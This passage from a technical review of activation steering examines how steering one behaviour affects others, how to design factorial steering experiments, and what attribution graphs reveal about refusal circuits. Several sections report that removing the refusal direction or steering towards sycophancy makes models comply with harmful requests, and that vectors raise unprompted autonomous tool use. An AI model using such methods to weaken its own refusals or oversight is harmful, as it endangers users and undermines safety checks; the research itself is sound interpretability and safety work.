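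The evidence is more divided on refusal. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered six models towards traits such as sycophancy and openness, then counted how often they complied with harmful requests. In five of the models, a vector's similarity to the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variance in its effect on compliance. Vectors that pointed away from refusal, including the one for sycophancy, generally made the models comply more. Ong and colleagues found no such relationship. The correlation between a vector's similarity to the refusal direction and its effect on refusal ranged from −0.22 to −0.11, whereas a useful safety check would need a clearly positive correlation.

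The two studies used different kinds of prompts. Li and colleagues used harmful requests written to get around refusals, so compliance had room to change. Only one-sixth of Ong and colleagues' prompts were borderline-harmful, and a model has little reason to refuse the others, so averaging over all six settings could hide a relationship. However, judging by the p-value Li and colleagues give for the exception, their correlations appear to rest on only about nine vectors per model.

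Li and colleagues also tested whether the overlap causes the effect. They subtracted from each vector its component along the refusal direction. This typically reduced the effect on compliance by only 15% to 25%, rather than eliminating it as expected if that component caused the whole effect. They suggest that refusal involves several directions, or that later layers recreate the missing component. A large overlap with refusal is therefore a reasonable warning sign, but a vector with little overlap may still be unsafe.

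### Forecasting side effects without steering

Ong and colleagues needed about 128,000 steered replies per model to measure the matrix, so they also tried to predict it using between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary replies. For each reply, they recorded the model's activations at the layer where they would inject a steering vector and again four or five layers later. For each behaviour $j$, they trained a probe $r_j$ to predict its score from the later activation. They also fitted a matrix $W$ that predicts the later activation from the earlier one.

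To forecast the effect of steering behaviour $i$ on behaviour $j$, they used $W$ to estimate how the vector $v_i$ would change the later activation, and the probe to estimate how that would change the score:

$$\hat M_{ij} = r_j^\top W v_i$$

Swapping the behaviours gives $r_i^\top W v_j$, which can have the opposite sign. The method also covers behaviours that researchers can detect but have no working vector for.

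Ong and colleagues tested the forecasts on vectors whose measured effects they had not used to tune the method. In the 10% of cases with the largest predicted effects, the forecast got the sign right 68%, 78% and 71% of the time across the three models. Always guessing the more common sign would have been right 50% to 58% of the time. But cosine similarity alone scored 66%, 75% and 67% on its own top 10%, and these differences are within the margin of error. The forecast has a clearer advantage in ranking all the side effects of a new vector. For behaviours with reliable probes, its rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity.

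A researcher could use the forecast to decide which side effects to test first, but not to rule any out, because the 10% of cases it flagged contained only about a fifth of the largest effects. A behaviour's average response to other vectors predicted the size of an effect better than the forecast did, because some behaviours are easy to change with almost any vector. Calculating that average requires steering the model many times first.

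Most of the error seems to come from the probes. When Ong and colleagues replaced the predicted change in activation with the real one, the forecasts clearly improved only for Gemma-3-12B. When they refitted the probes using the measured effects of other vectors, the rank correlation rose to 0.65–0.70. The later activations therefore contain much more information about side effects than probes trained on ordinary text can extract.

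### Refusal, hallucination, bias and sycophancy

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, studied behaviours closer to the usual safety concerns. They used five steering methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to remove refusal, reduce hallucination or reduce bias, then measured the other behaviours. They measured sycophancy but never steered it. Their measure of side effects, which they call entanglement, is

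$$\text{Entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D}\left(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\right)^2}$$

where $D$ is the set of tests for behaviours other than the target, and $y_d$ is the score on test $d$. Squaring stops gains and losses from cancelling out, and it gives large changes more weight. The table shows the results in percentage points, averaged over methods and models.

| Behaviour measured | Removing refusal | Reducing hallucination | Reducing bias |
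|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviours, including sycophancy | 12.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Moral judgement | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Misconceptions and distorting users' views | 6.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Hallucination | 3.2 | – | 2.2 |
| Bias | 2.8 | 2.9 | – |
| Refusal | – | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

Removing refusal consistently made the models more sycophantic. Li and colleagues found that steering towards sycophancy generally made models comply with more harmful requests, so less refusal and more sycophancy may each lead to the other. One possible reason is that refusing a request and contradicting a user both involve resisting what the user wants. But the two studies used different vectors and mostly different models, and neither tested this explanation.

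The large side effects of removing refusal do not necessarily mean that refusal is unusually closely connected to other behaviours. The best methods were also much better at removing refusal than at reducing bias, and stronger interventions tend to have larger side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) found this link between strength and side effects using eleven measures of side effects in two Gemma-2 models. It also found that no steering method had a consistently better trade-off between intended change and side effects than prompting the model. In Siu and colleagues' study, one method that worked well on refusal produced 6.0 to 9.7 units of intended change per unit of entanglement when removing refusal, but only 2.0 to 4.2 when reducing bias.

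Siu and colleagues attribute 84.3% of the entanglement to harmful changes. By count, only 52% of the changes were harmful, while 35% were beneficial and the rest were zero. The harmful share of entanglement is higher because the harmful changes were larger. Random variation also adds to entanglement, because the changes are squared and so can't cancel out. Each social behaviour had only about 110 prompts, so a single changed reply moves its score by almost a point. When the researchers removed refusal, 99% of the entanglement with social behaviours was harmful, which noise would not produce. When they reduced hallucination and bias, the harmful shares were 62% and 67%, closer to the 50% we might expect from random changes.

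The same intervention could also have opposite side effects in different models. Reducing one kind of hallucination made Gemma-2-2B agree more with left-leaning opinions and Llama-3.1-8B agree more with right-leaning ones. Side effects measured in one model therefore may not occur in another.

Siu and colleagues also tried steering only when a prompt resembled those the vector was meant for. This often reduced entanglement without losing the intended effect, but it worked poorly for bias because ordinary prompts triggered the steering too often. The models' replies were at most 64 tokens, so side effects that develop later in an answer would not appear in any of these results.

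### Five vectors and one pattern of agency

Side effects can be so broad that vectors for different traits seem to do the same thing. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, made vectors for five traits in Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B. The model worked on 50 tasks in which it could search the web, run code, read or write files, or ask the user for help. Without steering, 78% of its tool calls were questions to the user.

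The table gives the effect of adding each vector, measured in standard deviations. The autonomy score counts tasks in which the model asked no questions, tool use counts other tool calls, and risk is the share of calls that ran code or wrote files.

| Vector added | Autonomy | Tool use | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Tool use | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| Persistence | 1.29 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
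| Risk-taking | 1.29 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Deference | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

Every vector raised the autonomy score, including the one for deference, which should have lowered it. Yap concludes that all five mainly change a single disposition to act independently instead of asking. The vectors were nearly perpendicular (the largest cosine similarity was 0.086), so their similarity did not predict their shared effect. But they came from four different layers, which makes most of these angles hard to interpret. Only the vectors for tool use and risk-taking came from the same layer, and their similarity was −0.065.

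The autonomy score exaggerates how much the vectors have in common. A model that makes no tool calls has asked no questions, so it counts as fully autonomous. Yap reports that the persistence and risk-taking vectors mostly suppressed questions without replacing them with other actions, yet these two have the highest autonomy scores. The deference score adds no evidence, because it is the reverse of the autonomy score.

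The evidence for a shared pattern is stronger for the other three vectors, which all made the model use other tools more, though they favoured different ones. At the strengths that worked best, the tool-use vector led mainly to web searches, while the autonomy vector led to a mix of searching and running code. Yap did not test random vectors, so some of the fall in questions could come from disturbing the model in any direction.

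### The missing condition

All of these experiments steer one vector at a time, so they show how steering one behaviour affects others, but not whether steering several vectors together has an effect equal to the sum of their separate effects. Ong and colleagues' forecast cannot answer this either, because it is linear and so predicts zero interaction whatever the model does.

The matrix also gives little evidence about whether a cross-effect depends on the situation. Ong and colleagues compared separate halves of the prompts in Gemma-3-4B and found that the differences between the six settings reproduced poorly, with a correlation of 0.28.

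Occasionally, the separate effects alone show that the joint effect cannot be their sum. In Yap's experiment, the unsteered model asked an average of 1.04 questions per task. At the same strength, the autonomy vector lowered this to 0.12 and the deference vector to 0.38. Adding the two reductions predicts −0.54 questions per task, which is impossible, so the vectors would have to interact positively on this scale. The interaction could come entirely from the floor at zero, or the vectors could also be redundant because they act on the same later computation. To tell these apart, a researcher would have to steer with both vectors at strengths low enough that the model still asks some questions.

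## How can several features be steered together to reveal interactions?

Factorial steering means steering several features in planned combinations to estimate both their main effects and their interactions. The two-by-two experiments proposed in earlier sections are the smallest version. Larger experiments involve more choices, and a poor choice can create an apparent interaction or hide a real one.

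### Designing the experiment

Each extra feature doubles the number of on–off combinations, so researchers have to be selective. Keeping only the features that change the behaviour when steered alone would exclude gated features and suppressors, which may do nothing alone. A specific hypothesis about a feature is a better reason to include it. If possible, researchers should add all the vectors at the same layer, so that the vectors pass through the same later layers and their combined length can be matched in the controls.

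A dose-response curve for each feature shows which doses have a moderate effect without damaging the text. Testing two features at three levels each (off, half and full) takes nine conditions instead of four, but it also shows whether one feature's effect accelerates as its own dose rises. This matters because two vectors together usually push the model further than one. If they are perpendicular and equally long, their sum is √2, or about 1.41, times as long as either. An experiment on features A and B could therefore include these conditions:

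| Conditions | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Neither, A, B, both | Gives the four scores in the interaction formula |
| A alone and B alone at 1.41 times the dose | Shows what a longer push in one direction does |
| A random vector as long as B, alone and with A | Shows how A interacts with an arbitrary second push |
| A random vector as long as A, alone and with B | Does the same for B |

Researchers should use several random vectors and also run each one alone, because random vectors have effects of their own. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) steered Qwen3-1.7B strongly in random directions, and the variety of words in its replies fell to 65% of normal.

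Researchers should use the same prompts in every condition and a baseline that leaves room for the behaviour to rise or fall. They should also choose the outcome scale before seeing the results and give the judge the same instructions throughout.

Researchers should check the coherence of replies in more than one way. Common detectors flag replies that are very short or that repeat a word many times in a row. In one of Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's conditions, such a detector flagged no replies, although word variety was 35% of normal and every reply either repeated a five-word phrase or used too few different words. Researchers should also report how many replies are damaged in each condition, not just delete them. If they delete half the replies in the joint condition and none in the others, the four averages no longer describe the same set of prompts.

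### Three features at a time

With three features, the pure three-way interaction is the A–B interaction with C on minus the A–B interaction with C off:

$$I_{ABC} = Y_{111} - Y_{110} - Y_{101} - Y_{011} + Y_{100} + Y_{010} + Y_{001} - Y_{000}$$

This takes all eight combinations. A common shortcut subtracts only the single effects from the joint result:

$$R = Y_{111} - Y_{100} - Y_{010} - Y_{001} + 2Y_{000} = I_{AB} + I_{AC} + I_{BC} + I_{ABC}$$

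Here each pairwise term is measured with the third feature off. If A and B have an interaction of −12 and C has no effect, $R$ is −12 even though there is no three-way interaction. The Dark Triad study had the same problem because it did not test features in pairs.

*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026) did test the pairs but still reported $R$ as the three-way interaction. The study changed prompts rather than internal features, but the arithmetic is the same. It asked five OpenAI models to solve 164 programming problems under all 27 combinations of output format (free, JSON or XML), persona (none, a generic developer or an expert) and urgency (none, moderate or extreme).

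Their figures for GPT-4o illustrate that $R$ can be near zero even when the terms in it are not. The model solved 130 problems with no constraints. The separate effects of JSON, the generic persona and moderate urgency predict 140 for all three together, and the model solved 139, so $R$ is −1 problem, or −0.6 percentage points. For JSON and the persona without urgency, the separate effects predict 126, but the model solved 123. That pair therefore has an interaction of −3 problems, and the other three terms in $R$ must add up to +2. Differences this small could easily be noise, but they show how terms of opposite sign can nearly cancel.

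$R$ was largest in magnitude in GPT-4o-mini, where it averaged −7.6 points and was negative in all eight triple combinations. Jadhav and colleagues call this "super-additive degradation". The most extreme case combined JSON, moderate urgency and the expert persona. JSON and moderate urgency each helped when used alone, and the predicted score for all three was 85.4%. The model scored 73.2%, compared with 73.8% with no constraints, so the combination mostly lost the gains from the separate constraints, with little change from the baseline.

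The eight negative results are also not fully independent, because the formula for $R$ contains the baseline twice and all eight combinations share one baseline. If the model solved three problems too few in the baseline condition by chance, every $R$ would be six problems, or 3.7 points, too low. Some of the values for GPT-4o may instead reflect a ceiling on its scores. The predicted scores for its XML combinations were between 92.1% and 94.5%, but it never scored above 87.8%.

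### Why a small interaction needs 16 times the sample

Suppose a two-by-two experiment has $N$ replies, split equally between the four conditions, and the scores within each condition have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The main effect of A compares the half of the replies with A on to the half with A off. The interaction combines four averages, each from a quarter of the replies. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) gives the standard errors:

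$$\text{SE}_{\text{main}} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{N/2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N/2}} = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt N}, \qquad \text{SE}_{I} = \sqrt{4 \cdot \frac{\sigma^2}{N/4}} = \frac{4\sigma}{\sqrt N}$$

The interaction's standard error is twice that of the main effect. If the interaction is also half the size of the main effect, its signal-to-noise ratio is four times lower. Standard error falls with the square root of the sample size, so reaching the same ratio takes $4^2 = 16$ times as many replies in total. This agrees with the earlier figure of eight times as many runs per condition, because measuring an interaction takes four conditions and a single effect takes two.

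For a behaviour that occurs in about half of replies, $\sigma$ is 0.5. An 80% chance of detecting a main effect of 20 percentage points then takes about 196 independent replies in total, while the same chance of detecting an interaction of 10 points takes about 3,136. With only 196 replies, the chance of detecting that interaction is about 10%. The estimates that reached significance would on average be more than three times too large, so a significant interaction reported in a small study is probably exaggerated.

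The factor of 16 depends on the size of the interaction. Each row below has a main effect of 20 points:

| A's effect with B off | A's effect with B on | Interaction | Sample needed, relative to the main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25 | 10 | 16 times |
| 10 | 30 | 20 | 4 times |
| 0 | 40 | 40 | The same |

A complete gate is therefore as easy to detect as the main effect, while a modest reinforcement is much harder to detect. *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* gives similar figures for a medical trial, which needs 664 people to detect an interaction of 0.6 standard deviations and 10,624 to detect one of 0.15. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* also recommends choosing the sample size based on the shape of the interaction researchers expect.

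MRC CBU's *Is it really difficult to detect interactions?* argues that a balanced experiment can detect interactions as easily as main effects, and its simulations support this for an interaction twice the size of the main effect. The simulations code "on" as +1 and "off" as −1 and give both effects the same coefficient. In that coding, the main effect is twice its coefficient and the interaction is four times its coefficient. The two sources agree about an interaction of this size, which is the last row of the table, but they differ over what size to expect.

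The same simulations show why it helps to use the same prompts in every condition. When each subject took part in all four conditions and its scores were moderately correlated across them, the chance of detecting an effect rose from about 35% to 60%. In a steering experiment, the prompts correspond to the subjects, and researchers can calculate the interaction for each prompt and see how much it varies.

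### Running only some of the combinations

Sixteen features have $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ on–off combinations. A model with only single and pairwise terms has 137 unknowns, made up of one constant, 16 single effects and 120 pairwise effects. Researchers can therefore estimate it from a small, carefully chosen share of the combinations.

A fractional design uses a fixed rule to choose which combinations of features to run. With three features, coded +1 for on and −1 for off, one such rule is to run only the four combinations whose codes multiply to +1: A alone, B alone, C alone and all three. In each of these, C's code equals A's code times B's code, so the experiment cannot separate C's main effect from the A–B interaction. The measured effect of C is its main effect plus half of the A–B interaction. Suppose the behaviour score is 30 when A and B are both on and 10 otherwise, so that C has no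 effect. The four scores are then 10, 10, 10 and 30. They average 20 with C on and 10 with C off, so C appears to add 10 points.

Statisticians call this aliasing, and it becomes less harmful with more features. With five features, the same rule keeps 16 of the 32 combinations. Each single effect is then mixed only with a four-way interaction, and each pair only with a three-way one. If those three-way and four-way interactions are small, the 16 runs are enough to estimate one constant, five single effects and ten pairs. But no runs are left over to check whether they are small.

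If each feature is turned on at random with a probability of one half, independently of the others, no pair is systematically aliased with any other term. Some terms will still overlap by chance, so researchers need to test considerably more subsets than there are coefficients to fit. Ma and colleagues tested this in their experiments on removing 16 features. When they used 160 subsets to fit the 137 coefficients, adding pair terms improved the ranking of unseen subsets in only nine of the 18 combinations of model and task. It helped in 17 combinations with 192 subsets, and in all 18 with 224.

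### Sixteen steering directions at once

Ma and colleagues also steered random subsets of features. They took 16 SAE features that earlier published work had selected for correlating with correct answers on MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question. Each feature had a published steering strength and came from a different layer of Llama-3.1 8B, between layers 12 and 30. They sampled 1,024 of the 65,536 possible combinations and measured the model's accuracy on 1,400 questions under each one. They fitted their predictions on 512 combinations and tested them on the other 512.

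| Prediction uses | Rank correlation with actual accuracy | Variance left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Single effects | 0.587 | 64% |
| Single effects and pairs | 0.779 | 39% |

Single effects were therefore a poor guide to which combinations worked best. Including pairs helped considerably but still left 39% of the variation unexplained. Part of that 39% comes from errors in estimating 137 coefficients from 512 runs. If the unexplained variation behaves like random noise, those errors inflate it by a factor of about 1.37, and the share that pairs cannot explain is closer to 28%, which is still a lot for interactions among three or more directions.

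In the experiments on removing features, the additivity residual for single effects never exceeded about 8% in the main results. Steering probably explains some of the difference, but the designs also differ in other ways. The removed features were all at one layer, and the outcome was a logit. Here, a vector added at layer 12 changes the input to later layers before their own vectors are added, and the outcome is accuracy. Accuracy changes only when a different option overtakes the leading one, so a smooth, additive change in logits can make it jump. Measuring the right answer's logit in the same 1,024 runs would show how much of the non-additivity comes from these jumps.

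Single effects also tended to explain less of the variance when more directions were steered together. In a smaller version with 384 combinations, they left 26% unexplained with six directions and 79% with 20, although the increase was not steady.

Pairs improved the ranking in ten of the 14 subjects, most of all in chemistry, where the correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.71. In law, it fell from 0.51 to 0.42. Each subject had only 100 questions, so one changed answer moves its accuracy by one percentage point, and a model with 137 coefficients can easily fit that noise. The overall result is more reliable because it averages over all 14 subjects.

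For safety behaviours, random subsets would work best as a first stage. Researchers could use them to find pairs with large interactions, then run all four conditions for those pairs on new prompts. The second stage should hold the other features at the settings that matter in practice, because the first stage only gives each pair's interaction averaged over many settings of the other features.

### Addition, rotation and joint directions

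So far, steering with several features has meant adding their vectors. Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) describe two problems with this in *ORBIT*. Vectors can have very different lengths, so the longest dominates the sum. In Llama-3.2-3B, their longest trait vector at layer 7 was 2.8 times as long as the shortest. Vectors can also partly cancel each other. For example, the vectors for concise and expert replies had a cosine similarity of −0.45.

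ORBIT rotates the activation instead of adding to it. It first finds the small subspace that contains all the target directions and splits the activation into a part inside this subspace, $h_{\text{in}}$, and a part outside it, $h_\perp$. It then checks each token for target traits that the activation currently points away from, and combines their directions into a single direction $t$ of length one, giving more weight to the traits it opposes most. The new activation is

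$$h' = \lVert h_{\text{in}} \rVert\, t + h_\perp$$

so the part inside the subspace turns towards $t$ and the activation keeps its length. If the activation already leans towards every target, ORBIT changes nothing. An optional extra step adds a small push after the rotation.

A language model scored the replies from 0 to 10 for each target. The table shows the average scores with three targets at once. The traits came from a set of five (deception, evil, humour, empathy and sycophancy), and the tones included casual, cautious and concise.

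| Model | Targets | No steering | Addition | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Traits | 1.92 | 2.33 | 3.75 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Traits | 1.79 | 1.84 | 3.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Traits | 1.86 | 2.21 | 3.83 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Tones | 5.22 | 5.49 | 5.79 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Tones | 5.21 | 5.62 | 5.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Tones | 5.16 | 5.74 | 5.65 |

ORBIT was clearly better than addition for traits and about equal for tones. But ORBIT acted at every layer and addition at only a few, so the comparison does not show that rotation made the difference. Ghasemi and colleagues think ORBIT can move traits such as deception because it acts at every layer. Their conclusion that all the targeted traits improve together is true only on average. When two traits were targeted in Llama-3.2-3B, 57% of the targeted traits improved in a typical reply.

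The number of targets also seems to affect the scoring, even without steering. Each tone appears equally often in the tests with one, two and three targets, so an unsteered model should get the same average in all of them. But in Llama-3.2-3B, the unsteered average rose from 3.80 with one target to 5.06 with two and 5.22 with three. A researcher who compared single-target scores with joint ones could mistake this rise for an interaction, so the judge's instructions should stay the same for both.

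Plain addition is still the better tool for measuring interactions. When a researcher adds vector B, vector A stays the same, so any non-additivity comes from the later layers. Adding a second target to ORBIT also changes how far it turns the activation towards the first, so the interaction formula would mix the geometry of the method with the behaviour of the model.

Another approach is to extract a new direction for the combination itself. Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, did this with eight thinking styles from Carl Jung's theory of personality, which they use only as convenient labels. Models played fictional characters and answered a questionnaire that scored each character on every style. For a single style, the direction was the difference in average activations between the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring characters.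 For a pair of styles, Zai and colleagues ranked the characters by the sum of two scores and repeated the procedure. They then found the weighted sum of the two single directions that came closest to the joint one:

$$u_{12} = w_1 u_1 + w_2 u_2 + r$$

The joint direction has length one, so the length of $r$ measures how much of it the single directions miss. Over 12 pairs, this length averaged 0.38 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.35 in Qwen3-8B and 0.19 in Gemma-3-4B. Using single directions for unrelated styles instead gave averages of 0.77, 0.77 and 0.38, respectively. A remainder of length 0.38 means that the two single directions account for $1 - 0.38^2$, or 86%, of the joint direction's squared length.

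Some of the remainder may be sampling noise, since each direction comes from only 20 characters and the joint ranking selects different characters. Extracting the same single direction from two separate groups of characters would show how much noise to expect. Zai and colleagues also did not test whether the weighted sum steers the model the same way as the joint direction. Even a perfect match between these two directions would not show that the single directions' effects on behaviour add.

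In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) still used plain addition, but added each vector at the layer where it worked best alone. In Llama-3.1-8B, they added the vector for the reply's language at layer 6 and the one for conciseness at layer 14. Steering with both generally worked less well than asking the model for a short answer in the target language, and results varied widely between languages. In one example that the paper presents as a success, the model answers a question about vaccines and herd immunity in a few words of faulty German, without explaining herd immunity.

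The two vectors were nearly perpendicular at most layers but overlapped slightly at late ones, and Kang and colleagues suggest that this overlap made the combination less reliable. But they added the vectors at earlier layers, so the overlap is at most an indirect cause. Their measure of conciseness may also have made the combination look less reliable. They counted tokens, and some languages need more tokens to express the same thing, so the language vector could lower the conciseness score without making the reply any wordier. A comparison with prompting also cannot show whether the vectors interact, because that requires scores for each vector alone on the same outcomes.

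### Does strong steering create states the model never reaches?

Steering can push activations further than any prompt would. In Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's experiments on Qwen3-1.7B, the average activation had a length of about 1,577 over the tokens of the prompt, and the steering vectors for single features were up to 1,000 long. An interaction measured under such strong steering might result from damage to the model rather than from how its features normally work together.

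Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested part of this objection with three features: one related to philosophy of mind, one to the model's disclaimers about being an AI, and one to wonder. Subtracting any one of them at a strength of 500 left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. When they subtracted all three at that strength, the model sometimes kept the layout of a recipe but filled it with meaningless codes. Subtracting three vectors is also a larger intervention than subtracting one, so the researchers compared this result with other interventions of about the same size.

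| What they steered | Length of the added vector | Replies with placeholder codes |
|---|---|---|
| The three features together | 955 | 7 of 72 |
| The philosophy feature alone | 1,000 | 1 of 90 |
| 50 random directions | 1,000 | 6 of 2,400 |
| Five other sets of three features | About 955 | 0 of 360 |

The size of the push therefore doesn't explain this failure, and the choice of features matters. The evidence for an interaction is weaker, because the confidence intervals for the three features together and for the philosophy feature alone overlap slightly. Four of the seven placeholder replies also came from the recipe prompt.

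The comparison also does not show that the steered states are natural. Steering the three features, the single feature or the random directions reduced word variety to between 56% and 65% of normal. Steering the other sets of three features produced no placeholder codes, but it caused ordinary breakdowns, such as repeated words, in 8% to 54% of replies, compared with 4%. An SAE feature's activity also cannot fall below zero. The philosophy feature is probably inactive on a recipe, and if so, subtracting it creates a state that no prompt could produce. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the three features are jointly necessary for writing meaningful content, but setting the features to zero would be a fairer test.

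Milder steering can avoid much of the damage. In Gemma-2-2B, subtracting a disclaimer feature at a strength of 200, about a quarter of the typical activation length, cut the share of replies with a disclaimer from 97% to 61%. The share of replies speaking as "we" rose from 6% to 100%, and 89% of the replies passed the strict check for repetition and variety.

Researchers can also use the model's own activations to set the steering strength. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) ran prompts containing ten worked examples of a word task, first with the right answers and then with the answers shuffled. The difference in activations shows how far a real change in the prompt moves them, and in one condition the paper scales the steering vector to that length. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) finds separate regions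 of activation space for English, Chinese and Greek text. Its method for steering between languages chooses the strength for each input so that the new activation lands inside one of these regions.

Interactions are harder to detect with weaker steering. If the later layers respond smoothly, halving both vectors cuts the interaction to about a quarter, so detecting it with the same confidence takes about 16 times as many replies. A reasonable compromise is to run the experiment at full strength and repeat it at half strength with more prompts. An interaction that shrinks to about a quarter is consistent with a smooth response that also occurs at ordinary activity levels. If it disappears or changes sign at half strength, the full-strength result may come from a threshold or from damage to the model.

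## What do attribution graphs show about interactions, and what do they leave out?

A factorial experiment can combine only a few features, and a feature dictionary can contain millions. Attribution graphs can narrow the choice. For a single prompt, a graph traces which features contributed to which later features and, through them, to the next token. But the contributions along its edges are added together, so a graph can fail to show an interaction between its features.

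### Building a graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts with transcoders. A transcoder predicts a feed-forward block's output from its input, so the transcoder's features stand in for the block's computation.

The researchers, who work at Anthropic, used cross-layer transcoders. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output at that layer and all later ones. If $a^{k}$ lists the feature activities at layer $k$, the predicted output at layer $\ell$ is

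$$\hat y^{\,\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W^{k \to \ell}\, a^{k}$$

The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, had 30 million features, with about 235 active on an average token. Transcoders that each cover a single layer also work, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses them to find circuits in the open Qwen-3 models.

The researchers then choose a prompt, record the attention patterns and normalisation factors from the model's normal run on it, and treat them as constants so that one feature's direct effect on another is linear. They also add "error nodes" to restore whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. On that prompt, the resulting replacement model has exactly the same activations and output as the original.

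With those parts fixed, every edge is a multiplication. If $a_s$ is the activity of the source feature and $w_{s\to t}$ is the weight connecting it to the target, then

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

where $h_t$ is the target's total input. A source with an activity of 3 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1.5, whatever else is active. The target becomes active if $h_t$ exceeds its threshold.

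Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the last step is to prune the graph. The researchers take the absolute value of each edge and divide it by the total for all edges into the same target, which gives each source's share of the target's input. They multiply these shares along every path to the output and add up the products to measure each node's influence. They keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence, along with their most important edges. This usually removes about nine nodes out of ten.

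### Two equal edges can hide a gate

Suppose features A and B, with activities $a$ and $b$, both feed a later feature. The table compares two versions of that feature, one of which subtracts 1 from its input.

| $a$ | $b$ | Total from the two edges | $\max(0,\ 0.6a + 0.6b)$ | $\max(0,\ 0.6a + 0.6b - 1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
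| 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

On a prompt where A and B are both active, the graph has two edges of 0.6 in either version, and the pruning score gives A and B half of the influence each. But the effects of A and B add exactly in the first version, while in the second the feature is active only when both inputs are, which gives an interaction of 0.2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0.2. The edges alone do not show this difference.

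In the second version, ablating one input at a time shows that each is necessary, but adding the results counts the same effect twice. Removing either A or B lowers the output from 0.2 to 0, so the two losses add up to 0.4, although removing both lowers it by only 0.2. Ameisen and colleagues' transcoders use a threshold above which the whole input is passed on. The output would then jump from 0 to 1.2, and adding the single ablations would count all 1.2 twice.

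A researcher who also knows the threshold can work out whether the direct effects of A and B on this feature interact. If the total input stays above the threshold in all four conditions, the effects add exactly. An interaction arises only if removing A, B or both takes the input across the threshold. For the simple threshold in the table, the interaction, if any, is positive when the two edges have the same sign and negative when they have opposite signs. These results cover only the direct connections to one feature, with everything else held fixed.

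Ameisen and colleagues found real gates when they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. A feature that thresholds a sum of its inputs cannot detect a particular total in one step. Suppose it is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, which both make 5. The same four numbers contribute to 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so the combined input over those two problems is the same, and the feature must also be active for at least one of them, even though they make 4 and 6. The model therefore uses intermediate features, such as one that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. A single graph would not have been enough to identify these features, so the researchers examined their activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

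### The known-entity circuit

Attribution graphs show suppression as negative edges, which lower the target feature's total input. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used these edges to explain when Haiku declines to answer a question. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it could not find a record of such a person. A group of "can't answer" features promoted this reply. These features received positive input from features active in almost any user-assistant conversation, so declining appears to be the default.

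When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers had negative edges to the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "Basketball". We can write a simple version of the circuit as $\max(0,\ 3D - 4K - 1)$, where $D$ is 1 in a conversation with an assistant and $K$ is 1 when the model recognises the person. The output is 2 when only $D$ is 1 and 0 in the other three conditions, so the interaction is −2. A researcher who activated the known-person features outside a conversation with an assistant would see no effect on the "can't answer" feature.

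Interventions in the original model supported this account of the circuit. Strengthening the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Weakening them in the Jordan prompt sometimes led to replies such as "Hypothetical". But activating the features for unfamiliar names in the Jordan prompt was not enough to make the model decline to answer. The interventions also needed to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

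This work builds on earlier SAE experiments by Ferrando and colleagues, who found features for known and unknown entities and showed that these features affect whether a model treats a question as answerable. The graphs show a possible route for that effect, through the "can't answer" features.

The same circuit may explain some hallucinations. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he did not write. Several known-answer features were weakly active, probably because the name was familiar. Suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. Recognising a name can therefore switch off the default refusal even when the model does not have the answer.

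To test whether the known-answer features act mainly by suppressing the "can't answer" features, researchers could strengthen the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt while holding the "can't answer" features at their normal activity for that prompt. If suppression is the only route, this should not change how often the model declines.

### What fixed attention and normalisation hide

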